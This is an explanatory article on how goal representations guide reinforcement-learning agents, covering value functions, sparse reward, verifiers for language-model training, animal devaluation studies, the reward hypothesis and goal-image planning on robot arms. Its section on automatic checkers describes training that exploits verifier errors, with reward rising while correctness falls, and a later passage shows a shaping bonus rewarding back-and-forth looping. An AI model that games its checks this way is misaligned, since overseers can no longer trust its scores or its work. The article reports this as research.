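# How internal goal representations guide trial-and-error learning in artificial agents

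## Trial-and-error learning in artificial agents

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a chess program, the controller of a robot arm, or a language model that writes and runs code. Some agents follow rules that a programmer wrote in advance, while others learn by trial and error, which researchers call reinforcement learning. These agents try actions, receive a score for what happened, and become more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. This method requires only some way to score what the agent did, not a teacher who knows the right action at every moment.

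Many agents that learn by trial and error store an internal description of the state they are meant to bring about, along with a record of their scores. The description may be a position on a map, a photograph of a tidy table, or a sentence such as "the red block is on the blue block". This description is called a goal representation, and the state it describes is the goal.

### States, actions and rewards

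Researchers usually divide the problem into time steps. At each step the agent is in some state, meaning everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. In a maze, the state is the agent's position, the actions are moves in four directions, and the reward might be 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. One run from the start to the exit is called an episode.

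Real agents often cannot observe the full state. A robot's camera may show a door, but the building may have many doors that look alike, and the right action may be different at each one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, uses this example to explain why an agent must combine its current observations with earlier ones. The learning rules are simplest to explain for an agent that always knows where it is.

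The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. For each state, the policy gives the probability of each available action, and the agent learns by changing those probabilities. An agent that always took the action with the best record so far would never find out whether a neglected action was better, so designers build in some variation. In a common scheme, the agent usually takes the action that looks best but picks one at random on, say, one step in ten.

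### Return, discount factor and value function

A move that earns nothing now may be the only way to the exit, so the agent has to aim at the total of its rewards and not at the next one. The return is that total, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the arithmetic for γ = 0.99. An agent that collects a reward of 1 after 15 steps has a return of 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86, while one that takes 17 steps gets 0.84. Delay lowers the return, so when there is only one reward, the quickest route to it is the best. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward would count. One can also read γ as the chance that the interaction continues after each step, so a discount factor of 0.99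 corresponds to a one in a hundred chance of stopping.

Because an agent cannot know its return in advance, it learns a value function that estimates the return from each state. The value of state s, written V(s), is the return the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows its policy from there. In the maze, the last cell before the exit earns no reward but has a high value because the exit is one step away.

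If an agent knows where each action leads, it can choose the action that leads to the state with the highest value. If it doesn't know, it can learn a value for each pair of state and action, written Q(s, a), and choose the action with the highest value in its current state.

### The temporal-difference update

One way to learn a value function is to wait until an episode ends, add up what the agent actually received after each state, and shift the estimate for that state some way toward the sum. This works, but nothing changes until the episode is over, and some tasks have very long episodes or none that end. Temporal-difference learning corrects an estimate after every single step. It uses the estimate for the next state as a stand-in for everything still to come. After a step that starts in state s, pays a reward r and leads to state s′, the rule is:

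V(s) ← V(s) + α × (r + γV(s′) − V(s))

The step size α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The quantity r + γV(s′) is a new estimate of the value of s, based on more information than the old one because it includes one step that actually happened. The difference between the new estimate and the old one is the temporal-difference error.

Suppose the old estimate for s is 0.2, the estimate for s′ is 0.8, the step pays no reward, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. Then:

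V(s) ← 0.2 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.2) = 0.46

The agent received nothing on this step, and the estimate more than doubled, because the step led somewhere promising.

The agent corrects one estimate with another, but each correction also uses the reward received, which keeps the process from being circular. No further rewards follow the end of an episode, so the estimate there depends only on the reward, and over many episodes this information spreads back toward the start. For an agent that keeps its estimates in a table and follows a fixed policy, the estimates provably converge to the true values if the agent keeps visiting every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

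A variant called Q-learning applies the same correction to the values of actions. It calculates the new estimate as if the agent will take the action with the highest estimated value in the next state, whatever the agent actually does there. Q-learning can therefore learn the values of a good policy from the behaviour of a worse one, including the agent's own early attempts.

### Neural networks, world models and recorded data

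A table with one number per state is enough for a small maze, but it does not work for a robot with a camera, which will hardly ever see exactly the same image twice. Such agents use a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. Each change is guided by the gradient, a calculation that gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small adjustment would improve the result.

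In these agents, the weights determine the policy, the value function or both. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) notes that with a table, an agent can usually find the best policy from the best values by a simple lookup, but that this connection is weaker when networks approximate the policy and the values. Actor-critic learning, a popular family of methods, combines a learned policy with a learned value function.

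An embedding is a vector of numbers that a network computes from an observation or a goal. An image of many thousands of pixels may become a few hundred numbers that keep the information relevant to the task and leave out much of the rest. Embeddings are also easy to compare by calculating the distance or angle between them.

A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from an action. It lets an agent try out actions on the model before trying them for real, whereas an agent without one has to learn its policy or values directly from experience. Offline learning is learning from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, such as logs of people driving, without any new attempts. It suits tasks in which attempts are slow or dangerous, but the agent cannot test what would have happened if a driver had acted differently.

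### Sparse reward

A reward is sparse when it is zero almost everywhere. Designers like sparse rewards because they are easy to state, such as 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise, but they are a serious obstacle to learning. If an agent's estimates all start at 0, the temporal-difference error on every step before it first reaches the exit is 0 + γ × 0 − 0 = 0. After ten thousand steps without reaching the exit, its estimates are unchanged, and it has not even learned which corridors are dead ends. When it first reaches the exit, the update changes only the estimates at the very end of the route. Each later success extends the changes roughly one step further back.

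An agent's first success takes longer when more steps have to go right. An agent that picks among four moves at random will produce a particular sequence of six moves about once in 4,096 tries, and a particular sequence of ten about once in a million. Usually more than one sequence reaches the goal, so the agent's real chances are better, but they can still fall very steeply as tasks get longer.

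The same trouble occurs in training large language models. In a common method, GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to one problem, a checker scores each answer, and training shifts the weights toward the answers that scored above the group's average. If every answer fails, every score equals the average, and the model has no better answer to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such training, describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The cause was the task's difficulty rather than a bug. The model could not do the task, so every answer in every group failed and the model learned nothing.

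*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this point beyond GRPO to three other training methods, including MaxRL, which it proposes. Under all of them, a problem with no correct attempts contributes no gradient. MaxRL gives extra weight to hard problems, and in tests on a maze and on school mathematics with a small language model, it left fewer problems without any correct attempt than GRPO did. This improvement comes from learning more from rare successes, so MaxRL still learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails.

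Evidence is mixed on the obvious remedy of rewarding partial progress. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained language models on a graph search task, which requires finding a path through a network of connected points. They tried methods that used denser rewards, encouraged more varied answers, or divided the credit for an outcome more finely among the steps that led to it. None of these methods raised the success rate above zero when the starting model never produced a correct answer. Adding easier examples to the training set, without changing the learning algorithm, eventually enabled the model to solve the original hard task. Prakash and Buvanesh had to write their own versions of several methods because the official code was unavailable, so some of the failures could be due to their implementations rather than the methods themselves.

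Partial credit worked better in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which trained models to write programs. On problems that the model never solved, a reward for passing every test gave a gradient of zero, so the model learned nothing. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed made the gradient nonzero and started learning, although fewer than 1% of programs passed every test at that stage. By the end of training, the chance of solving a problem within a fixed number of attempts had risen by nearly 100 percentage points.

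The two results probably differ because the kinds of failures differed. One failed program may pass three of ten tests while another passes none, and the first is likely to be closer to a correct program. Partial credit can help only if failed attempts differ in ways related to success and the score reflects those differences.

### What an internal goal adds

An agent with a goal representation can judge its attempts before it receives any reward, by measuring how far the state it reached is from the state it wants. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a strict and a graded form of this comparison. The strict form gives 1 if the state is the goal and 0 if it is not, which is a sparse reward. The graded form scores similarity. For example, if the state is a camera image and the goal is a sentence, networks can turn both into embeddings and use the angle between the two vectors as the score.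 Two failed attempts can then receive different scores, which gives the agent something to learn from at the start of training. However, a score that treats the wrong states as close to the goal will steer the agent toward them.

### The two-room grid

A small example shows most of what can go right and wrong with such comparisons. It uses a grid with five columns and three rows. A pair of numbers gives a cell's column and then its row, counting from the bottom left. S marks the start, G the goal, and # a wall.

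```
row 3    .  S  #  G  .
row 2    .  .  #  .  .
row 1    .  .  .  .  .

column   1  2  3  4  5
```

The wall fills cells (3,2) and (3,3) and divides the grid into a left and a right room. Cell (3,1) is the only doorway between them. The agent starts at (2,3), in the left room, and must reach (4,3), in the right one. It can move one cell up, down, left or right, and a move into the wall or off the edge leaves it where it was. The goal cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode; all other cells give 0.

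The goal is 2 cells from the start in a straight line, on the other side of the wall. The shortest legal route takes 6 moves: two down, two right through the doorway, and two up.

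## How a goal differs from a reward and from a value

A goal is the state, or set of states, that an agent is to bring about. A reward is the number it learns from, and a value is its estimate of the reward still to come. In the two-room grid, the goal is cell (4,3), and entering it earns the only reward, 1. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent takes the shortest route, the cell just below the goal has a value of 1, because the next move earns the reward. Cell (4,1), two moves away, has a value of 0.9, and the start, six moves away, has a value of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The goal cell itself has a value of 0 because the episode ends there, so an agent cannot find its goal by looking for the state with the highest value.

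Small changes to the grid task show how goal, reward and value differ. Removing the wall at (3,3) puts the start two moves from the goal and raises the start's value to 0.9, but the goal and the reward stay the same. If the designer raises the reward for arrival from 1 to 5, every value becomes five times as large, while the goal and the best route don't change. Values also fall if the agent wanders, because they describe the reward a particular policy will collect.

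### Goal-achievement functions

To use a goal, an agent needs some way to hold it and some way to tell whether it has reached it. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of agents that set their own goals, build both needs into their definition. A goal g is a pair:

g = (z_g, R_g)

Here z_g is the goal embedding, and R_g is the goal-achievement function, which takes a state and returns a number for how well that state satisfies the goal. In the grid, z_g is the coordinates (4,3), and R_g returns 1 if the agent is at those coordinates and 0 otherwise.

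A goal is easy to confuse with a reward because the number that R_g returns can serve as the reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, however, the agent receives a reward for each move but never has the rule that produced it. An agent that has the rule, R_g, can also apply it to a state it has only predicted, or to an old attempt at some other goal.

An exact match like this works when the state description can take only a limited number of values. A robot arm will almost never stop at exactly the same coordinates twice, so designers use a tolerance radius. The rule then returns 1 if the distance between the state's embedding and the goal's embedding is smaller than a chosen number ε (epsilon). Because ε is part of the goal, a careless choice changes the agent's task. With straight-line distance and a radius of 1.5, the grid's goal also includes the three nearest cells in the right room.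 With any radius above 2, it includes the start, which is on the wrong side of the wall, so the agent succeeds without moving.

Distance works poorly for a goal such as "grow any blue object", an example from the survey, because very different states satisfy it. Some designers instead train a classifier, a network that takes the state and the sentence as input and predicts whether the state satisfies the sentence. Colas and colleagues also describe an alternative in which a network turns the sentence into one specific arrangement of objects that would satisfy it, and the agent measures its distance from that arrangement.

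### Automatic checkers for language models

When developers train a language model on mathematics or programming, the goal is a correct response, and the goal-achievement function is an automatic checker, or verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, describes several designs. Answer checkers extract the final answer and compare it with a reference, using text rules, a numerical tolerance or symbolic algebra. Others run the response, for instance by testing a program or passing a proof to proof-checking software. Where neither is possible, a second language model can judge the response against the reference.

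*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) explains that, among these checkers, strict matching rules reject many valid answers to mathematics problems because of how the model wrote them, while language models acting as judges tend to accept wrong answers. The paper proposes keeping the fast rule as the main checker and using a small language model to recheck answers the rule rejects.

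Suppose a model answers correctly 10% of the time, and its checker passes 5% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the checker rewards 80 of the 100 correct ones and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so 36% of the rewards go to wrong answers. The model will still get more reward by becoming more accurate, as long as every wrong answer has the same small chance of passing. But if one style of wrong answer passes far more often than the rest, training can shift the model toward that style.

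Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out the conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls. They also show that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect the wrong answers that the checker accepts. Their remedy uses outside information from audits that check whether some of the answers are correct. In their experiments, including one with a language model, these partial audits reduced accepted errors and raised correctness.

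Whether something counts as an error depends on the goal. *Checking the Checkers* describes a model that reaches a right answer through faulty reasoning. Rewarding the model is appropriate if the goal is a right answer but a mistake if the goal is valid reasoning. Inspecting the reward cannot reveal which goal the designer had in mind.

### Outcome devaluation

Two agents can behave identically even if only one of them uses a goal representation. Psychologists encountered this problem in animals long ago. A rat may press a lever because the rat represents the food that pressing brings, or simply because pressing was rewarded before, and its behaviour during training looks the same in both cases. The review *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* calls the first kind of behaviour an action and the second a habit, and adds that long practice can turn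 an action into a habit.

Outcome devaluation tells them apart by making the food less attractive and changing nothing else. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, rats learned two actions, one for grain pellets and one for sucrose pellets. Each rat then ate one of these foods freely for an hour. For the next ten minutes, both actions were available but neither produced food. Withholding the food is essential, because a rat that received it could learn during the test that it no longer liked it, and might perform the action less for that reason. The researchers later repeated the test with the other food. They also offered both foods afterwards to check that the rats had lost interest in the one they had just eaten.

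Mice with limited training pass a similar test. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, they pressed the lever less after 45 minutes of feeding on the flavour they had been working for than after feeding on a different flavour. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* reports the opposite pattern in rats. After the researchers made the food nauseating, the rats went to the food tray less often, so the devaluation had worked, but they pressed the lever as much as rats whose food was still good. When pressing produced the food again, the animals given no further drug pressed less, as expected if a habit changes only through its consequences.

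The same test works in the grid. Suppose both agents learn to reach (4,3), and the target then moves to (5,1), in the bottom right corner. The first agent has a value function for the old target. It walks down, through the doorway and on to (4,1), where the new target is one move to the right. Its estimates are 0.9 for moving up and about 0.73 for moving right, so it moves up, toward the old target, which no longer gives a reward. Learning begins to correct the estimates only after the agent arrives there. With a step size of 0.5, the first unrewarded arrival lowers the estimate for (4,2) from 1 to 0.5 but leaves the estimate for (4,1) at 0.9.

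The second agent's network takes the agent's position and the goal as inputs. When someone changes the goal from (4,3) to (5,1), the agent's estimates at (4,1) become 1 for moving right and 0.81 for moving up, so it moves right without any new attempts. This assumes the network learned good estimates for (5,1) by practising that goal or generalising from others.

Passing the test is limited evidence, because the agent may already have learned how to respond to the change. It could have a separate habit for each goal it has practised and use the goal input only to choose among them. An agent without any goal representation could also pass if its state included a measure of hunger and it had often pressed the lever on a full stomach, since it would have learned a low value for doing so. The test is most informative when the agent has never met the change before.

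### Whether every goal can be a reward

A reward of 1 on arrival can express the goal "reach (4,3) as fast as possible". In 2004, Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If he is right, designers lose nothing when they replace a goal with a reward.

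In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested the hypothesis for Markov rewards, the usual kind, which depend only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. One way to specify a task is to list the acceptable policies. A reward expresses such a task if all the acceptable policies earn the highest possible return from the starting state and every other policy earns less.

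Their smallest impossible task has two states and two actions. In its shortest form, the agent acts once in the left state and then once in the right state, and must choose a different action in each. Let a and b be the rewards for actions 1 and 2 in the left state, and c and d the rewards for the same actions in the right state.

| Left state | Right state | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
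| action 1 | action 2 | a + γd | yes |
| action 2 | action 1 | b + γc | yes |
| action 1 | action 1 | a + γc | no |
| action 2 | action 2 | b + γd | no |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + γ(c + d), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. Because these totals are equal, no choice of a, b, c, d or γ can make both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones.

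The problem is that the correct action in the right-hand state depends on what the agent did in the left-hand one. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives an exact condition. A set of policies is the full set of best policies for some Markov reward only if each state can be given its own list of permitted actions such that the set consists of all policies that follow the lists. When such lists exist, a reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others is suitable. "Always go in the same direction" fails the condition because, in the two-room grid, every cell's list would have to include all four directions, which would also permit an agent to turn at every step. The task of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability fails too, since any reward that makes this mixture best makes playing rock every time equally good.

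Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. Fewer sets had one when the acceptable policies were less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. A reward that works in one environment may not work in another, because some tasks have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

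The two-state obstacle disappears if the state includes a memory of the previous action. The right state then splits in two, and the designer can reward action 2 after action 1 and action 1 after action 2. Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026) address a practical version of this problem in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*. Their goals are logical formulas about a whole run, such as visiting places A, B and C in that order and never entering D. The usual solution adds a record of progress through the formula to the agent's state, but building that record can become infeasible for long formulas. The researchers instead train a network to predict, from the run so far, whether the agent will satisfy the formula, and give the agent that network's internal features in place of the record.

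### Bowling's five axioms and the objections to them

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) ask what must be true of a goal for Sutton's claim to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Because an action's results may be uncertain, the preferences must also cover gambles between histories.

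Four of their five axioms come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Completeness requires either a preference or indifference between any two options. Transitivity rules out circular preferences, such as preferring an apple to a banana, a banana to chocolate, and chocolate to an apple. Independence requires that someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate. Continuity requires that if the banana ranks between the other two, a gamble on the apple or the chocolate at some odds is exactly as good as a banana for certain.

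Together these axioms guarantee that a single number, called utility, can rank all histories. One could then define the reward for a step as the amount by which it raises the utility, but that amount may depend on everything that came before, and the agent would need a complete memory to calculate it. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes this dependence. If A and B are two possible futures and t is a step that comes before either of them, it requires that:

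u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

Here u is the utility and γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which may differ from step to step. An earlier step can therefore weaken or erase a preference between two futures, but never reverse it. The two-state task requires a reversal, because action 2 in the right state is the better future after action 1 but the worse one after action 2. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward exists if and only if all five axioms hold.

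Critics accept this theorem but question whether real goals satisfy its conditions. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that the goals of living things often do not. For example, an animal that must gather food while keeping its average risk of death within a limit can violate independence. Suppose the limit is 10%, a meadow offers 10 units of food at a risk of 15%, and a hedge offers 4 units at a risk of 5%. The meadow breaks the limit, so the hedge is better. But if the animal spends half its days in its burrow, with no food and no risk, the meadow plan averages 5 units at 7.5% and the hedge plan averages 2 units at 2.5%. Both are now within the limit, so the meadow plan is better. Adding the same safe option to both plans has reversed the preference, which violates independence. The best plan is to toss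 a coin each day between meadow and hedge, which brings 7 units on average at a risk of exactly 10%. By contrast, when an agent can observe the full state and maximises a single reward, some policy without coin tosses always does at least as well as any policy with them.

Hamidi and Deacon also argue against completeness. They say that evolution produces both grass and grasshoppers, and that no common scale ranks one above the other. This argument is less persuasive about individual agents, because it concerns the products of evolution rather than the options one animal faces. Bowling and colleagues themselves mention a more relevant example, the difficulty of ranking justice against mercy.

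Aversion to risk can break the fifth axiom. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 with equal chance, then chooses to receive a further 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total that varies but averages 1.5, while choosing the opposite of the first number always gives exactly 1. An agent that dislikes variation enough should choose the opposite, which requires remembering the first number. Here too, adding the missing information to the state solves the problem. The limit on risk is harder to repair this way because it applies to an average over many possible runs, which no record of a single run contains. One response is to keep several rewards separate. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), Miura studies rewards made of several numbers, and Bowling and colleagues credit this work with proving that such rewards can express strictly more tasks than a single number can.

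### The form and the meaning of a goal

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, organise these results using the distinction between form and meaning from linguistics. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by the dog" differ in form but describe the same event. In reinforcement learning, they propose, the reward function is the form of the goal, and its meaning is the ranking of policies that results from it. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, and multiplying every reward by ten leaves the ranking unchanged. In these terms, Abel and colleagues' result is that some rankings have no Markov reward that expresses them. Abel and Ho overstate this result when they restate it for every finite environment. The original theorem establishes only that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. An environment with a single state has none, because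 a designer can reward the acceptable actions there.

The distinction is useful when a designer wants to add hints without changing the goal. Suppose the designer of the grid gives a bonus of 0.2 whenever the agent steps from the doorway into (4,1). With γ at 0.9, an agent at (4,1) can get 0.9 by going on to the goal, or about 0.95 by stepping back and forth between the doorway and (4,1) forever, so the hint has changed the goal. A 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues shows how to avoid this. The designer assigns a number Φ (phi) to every state and gives a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a step from s to s′. The agent then loses on steps backward what it gains on steps forward, after discounting, and gains nothing by going in circles. Abel and Ho compare this to a marathon runner who takes pride in beating yesterday's time. The runner must also mind getting slower, or the best plan would be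 to keep slowing down and then improving.

They also warn against combining goals by combining behaviours. In their example, a rat can have the goal of reaching a big piece of cheese and a small blue one, or the big piece and a small pink one. The two small pieces lie on different sides, so each goal has its own curved route. The average of these routes runs straight to the big cheese and misses both small pieces. The best route for the combined goal collects all three, and the rat can find it only by combining the goals before working out what to do. Mixing policies state by state is safe when both are best for the same reward, as the lists of permitted actions show, but it isn't guaranteed to give a good result when the policies serve different goals.

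### Goals that shape states, and goals as programs

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose starting with the goal rather than the description of the state, and using the goal to determine which states an agent should distinguish. Like Bowling and colleagues, they define a goal as a preference over possible experiences. They group together all the experiences that the goal treats as equally good, and call each group a telic state, from the Greek word for an end or purpose. For example, someone who only has to get to the park can treat every route there as the same, but someone who also wants coffee on the way must distinguish routes that pass the café from those that do not. More precisely, the groups consist of probability distributions over experiences, so the idea also covers agents and environments that behave unpredictably.

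This suggests how an agent could know that it should remember its previous action, which the two-state task left open. In that task, "different actions" and "same action twice" are unequal, so an agent that built its states from its goal would keep exactly that distinction. The proposal is weaker when goals change. If the goal is only to be in the right room, all six cells of that room are equivalent, and an agent that stored just the room would not know which cell it was in when its goal became (5,1). Amir and colleagues assume that the agent already has a fixed model of its environment, which would contain the missing detail, and they set aside how it acquires one.

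A computer program can also express a goal that depends on history. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) collected single-player games that people had invented, each with its own scoring rules, and translated them into short programs. Each program takes the sequence of states and actions from a player's game and returns a score. In Colas and colleagues' terms, the program's text is the goal representation, and running it is the goal-achievement function. Because programs consist of parts, Davidson and colleagues could also recombine them to generate new games that resemble the human ones.

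A one-line program can score the two-state task by returning 1 if the two actions differ and 0 otherwise. This program expresses the goal that no Markov reward could. An agent that learns from this score still has to remember its first action when it chooses its second, and it receives no score until the run ends.

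## Choosing actions by comparing predicted outcomes with the goal

The most literal way to use a goal is as a template against which the agent compares outcomes. The agent predicts the state that each possible course of action would lead to, measures how far that state is from the goal, and chooses the course that ends closest. It needs a world model to make the predictions and a measure of distance, but no reward signal or value function.

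### Origins of the template

Psychologists and computer scientists worked out the main parts of this idea around 1960. In a paper on creative thought that year, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that all new knowledge comes from blind variation followed by selection. Animals can carry out much of this process in their heads, where mistakes are less dangerous. To select among options there, an animal needs an internal criterion that substitutes for a trial in the world. For example, a preference for sweet food lets an animal choose what to eat without waiting to see whether it thrives on it. Such a criterion can be wrong, as with saccharin, which is sweet but has no food value.

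In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, also from 1960, George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram described behaviour as a test-operate-test-exit loop. Someone hammering a nail checks whether the head is flush with the wood, strikes if it isn't, checks again, and stops when it is. The difference between the nail's current and desired positions keeps the person hammering, without any reward.

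The General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon developed in the late 1950s, made a similar comparison in logic problems. It picked out a difference between the current expression and the goal expression, then looked in a table for an operation that reduces that kind of difference. If it could not yet apply the operation, it first worked on making the operation possible. People had to write the table and the list of differences by hand. In current systems, a distance between learned embeddings replaces the list of differences, and a learned world model replaces the table.

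### Planning toward a goal image

Suppose a robot has a camera, and someone gives it a photograph of the scene it should bring about. Planning then goes as follows.

1. An encoder, the network that turns images into embeddings, computes one embedding of the current camera image and another of the photograph. The second embedding is the template.
2. The planner draws a batch of candidate action sequences at random. Each is H actions long, where H is the planning horizon, the number of steps the planner looks ahead.
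3. For each candidate, the world model predicts the embedding after the first action, uses that prediction to make the next, and continues to the end of the sequence.
4. The planner scores each candidate by the distance between its last predicted embedding and the goal embedding.
5. The planner keeps the best few candidates and adjusts the random sampler so that it produces more like them. Steps 2 to 5 repeat several times.
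6. The robot executes only the first action of the resulting plan, takes a new image and starts again.

The score in step 4 is a cost, so lower is better:

C(a₁, …, a_H) = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖

Here a₁ to a_H are the candidate's actions, ẑ_H is the embedding that the world model predicts after the last of them, and z_g is the embedding of the goal image. The bars stand for the distance between the two embeddings. Some designers add up the absolute differences between their entries, and others add up the squared differences. For the embeddings (2, 5) and (3, 3), the first method gives 3 and the second gives 5.

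Steps 2 to 5 are the cross-entropy method, a general search procedure that Reuven Rubinstein published in the late 1990s. The sampler draws each number in each action from its own bell curve, and the planner refits these curves to the best candidates. Suppose a robot hand can move only left or right, and the goal is 8 cm to its right. The sampler starts with a curve centred on 0 and draws six moves: −6, −2, 1, 3, 5 and 9 cm. The world model predicts that they would leave the hand 14, 10, 7, 5, 3 and 1 cm from the goal. The planner keeps the best two, 5 and 9, and the sampler draws the next batch from a curve with their average, 7 cm, and their standard deviation, 2 cm. After several rounds, the planner uses the centres of the curves as its plan.

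Engineers call the whole loop model-predictive control. Replanning after every action limits the effect of a poor prediction, because each new plan starts from the actual outcome of the last action.

### From simulated tasks to robot arms

In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) showed that a general-purpose encoder can supply the template. They used DINOv2, an existing vision network, with its weights unchanged, and trained only the world model, on recorded behaviour without rewards. DINOv2 gives a separate embedding for each patch of an image, so the template keeps information about where things are.

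In simulation, the planner reached 98% of goals in a maze, 96% in a space with a wall and a door, 92% with a robot arm, and 90% in Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a given position and angle. Each figure comes from 50 pairs of starts and goals. DreamerV3, an earlier world model that the researchers retrained on the same recordings, reached every goal in the maze and wall tasks, but only 64% with the arm and 30% in Push-T. Zhou and colleagues' planner did worse when the pushing task used unfamiliar block shapes, reaching 34% of goals.

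In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) applied the method to real robot arms. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, in which a network learns to predict embeddings instead of pixels. The researchers first trained the encoder on a large collection of videos, most of them unrelated to robots. They then froze it and trained a world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of an arm that people operated remotely. The recordings included failures, and the training used no labels for task, reward or outcome. An action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for its opening.

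The team tested the system in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy that learned to imitate recorded behaviour and also takes a goal image.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
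| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Each percentage averages ten trials in each of two laboratories, so a single trial changes it by five points. Chance may therefore explain why the system did better at picking up and placing a cup than at grasping one, even though the longer task includes a grasp. The advantage over Octo is too large and too consistent across the grasping and placing tasks for chance to explain.

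The planner looked only one step ahead. For pick-and-place tasks, the researchers gave it three photographs in sequence: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The robot worked toward the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the last for 4. The researchers had therefore already divided the task into parts that a one-step planner could manage.

The lowest-cost action was not always accurate. In one reaching test, the correct move was 10 cm along one axis, but the lowest-cost move was only about 5 cm in that direction. The robot observed the scene again after each move, so it could cover the remaining distance later, and in three reaching tests it ended within 4 cm of the goal. The system was also sensitive to the camera's position, which the researchers chose by trying several positions by hand.

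Planning took 16 seconds per action, or almost five minutes for the 18 steps of a pick-and-place run. The same search with Cosmos, a world model that generates video, took four minutes per action even though it considered only a tenth as many candidates. Planning with Cosmos also succeeded less often at reaching and failed every pick-and-place trial.

### The straight-line failure in the two-room grid

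One step of lookahead is enough if every useful step makes the predicted state look more like the goal. The two-room grid breaks this condition. Suppose the encoder simply returns the agent's coordinates and the world model is perfect, so that only the scoring can be at fault. The shortest route then looks like this:

| Moves made | Cell | Straight-line distance to the goal | Moves still needed |
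|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2,3) | 2.00 | 6 |
| 1 | (2,2) | 2.24 | 5 |
| 2 | (2,1) | 2.83 | 4 |
| 3 | (3,1) | 2.24 | 3 |
| 4 | (4,1) | 2.00 | 2 |
| 5 | (4,2) | 1.00 | 1 |
| 6 | (4,3) | 0.00 | 0 |

The first necessary move raises the distance from 2 to 2.24. Moving left would raise it to 3, and pushing against the wall leaves it at 2. A planner that looks one step ahead therefore pushes against the wall every time it replans.

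If the planner scores only the final state, it needs five steps of lookahead before the detour beats standing still. With four steps, the detour ends at (4,1), which is as far from the goal as the start. If the planner scores every state along the way, it needs six steps, because over five steps the distances on the detour add up to 10.3, while those for standing still add up to 10.

Even with enough lookahead, the planner has to find the detour among its candidate sequences. There are 1,024 sequences of five moves, and only one ends closer to the goal than the start. A first batch of 800 sequences, drawn uniformly at random, would miss it about 46% of the time. If both rooms were one row deeper, with the doorway still at the bottom, the planner would need two more steps of lookahead and would face 16 times as many sequences. The world model's errors also build up as it predicts from its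 own predictions. Assran and colleagues cite both the growing number of sequences and the accumulating errors as reasons why planning far ahead is difficult.

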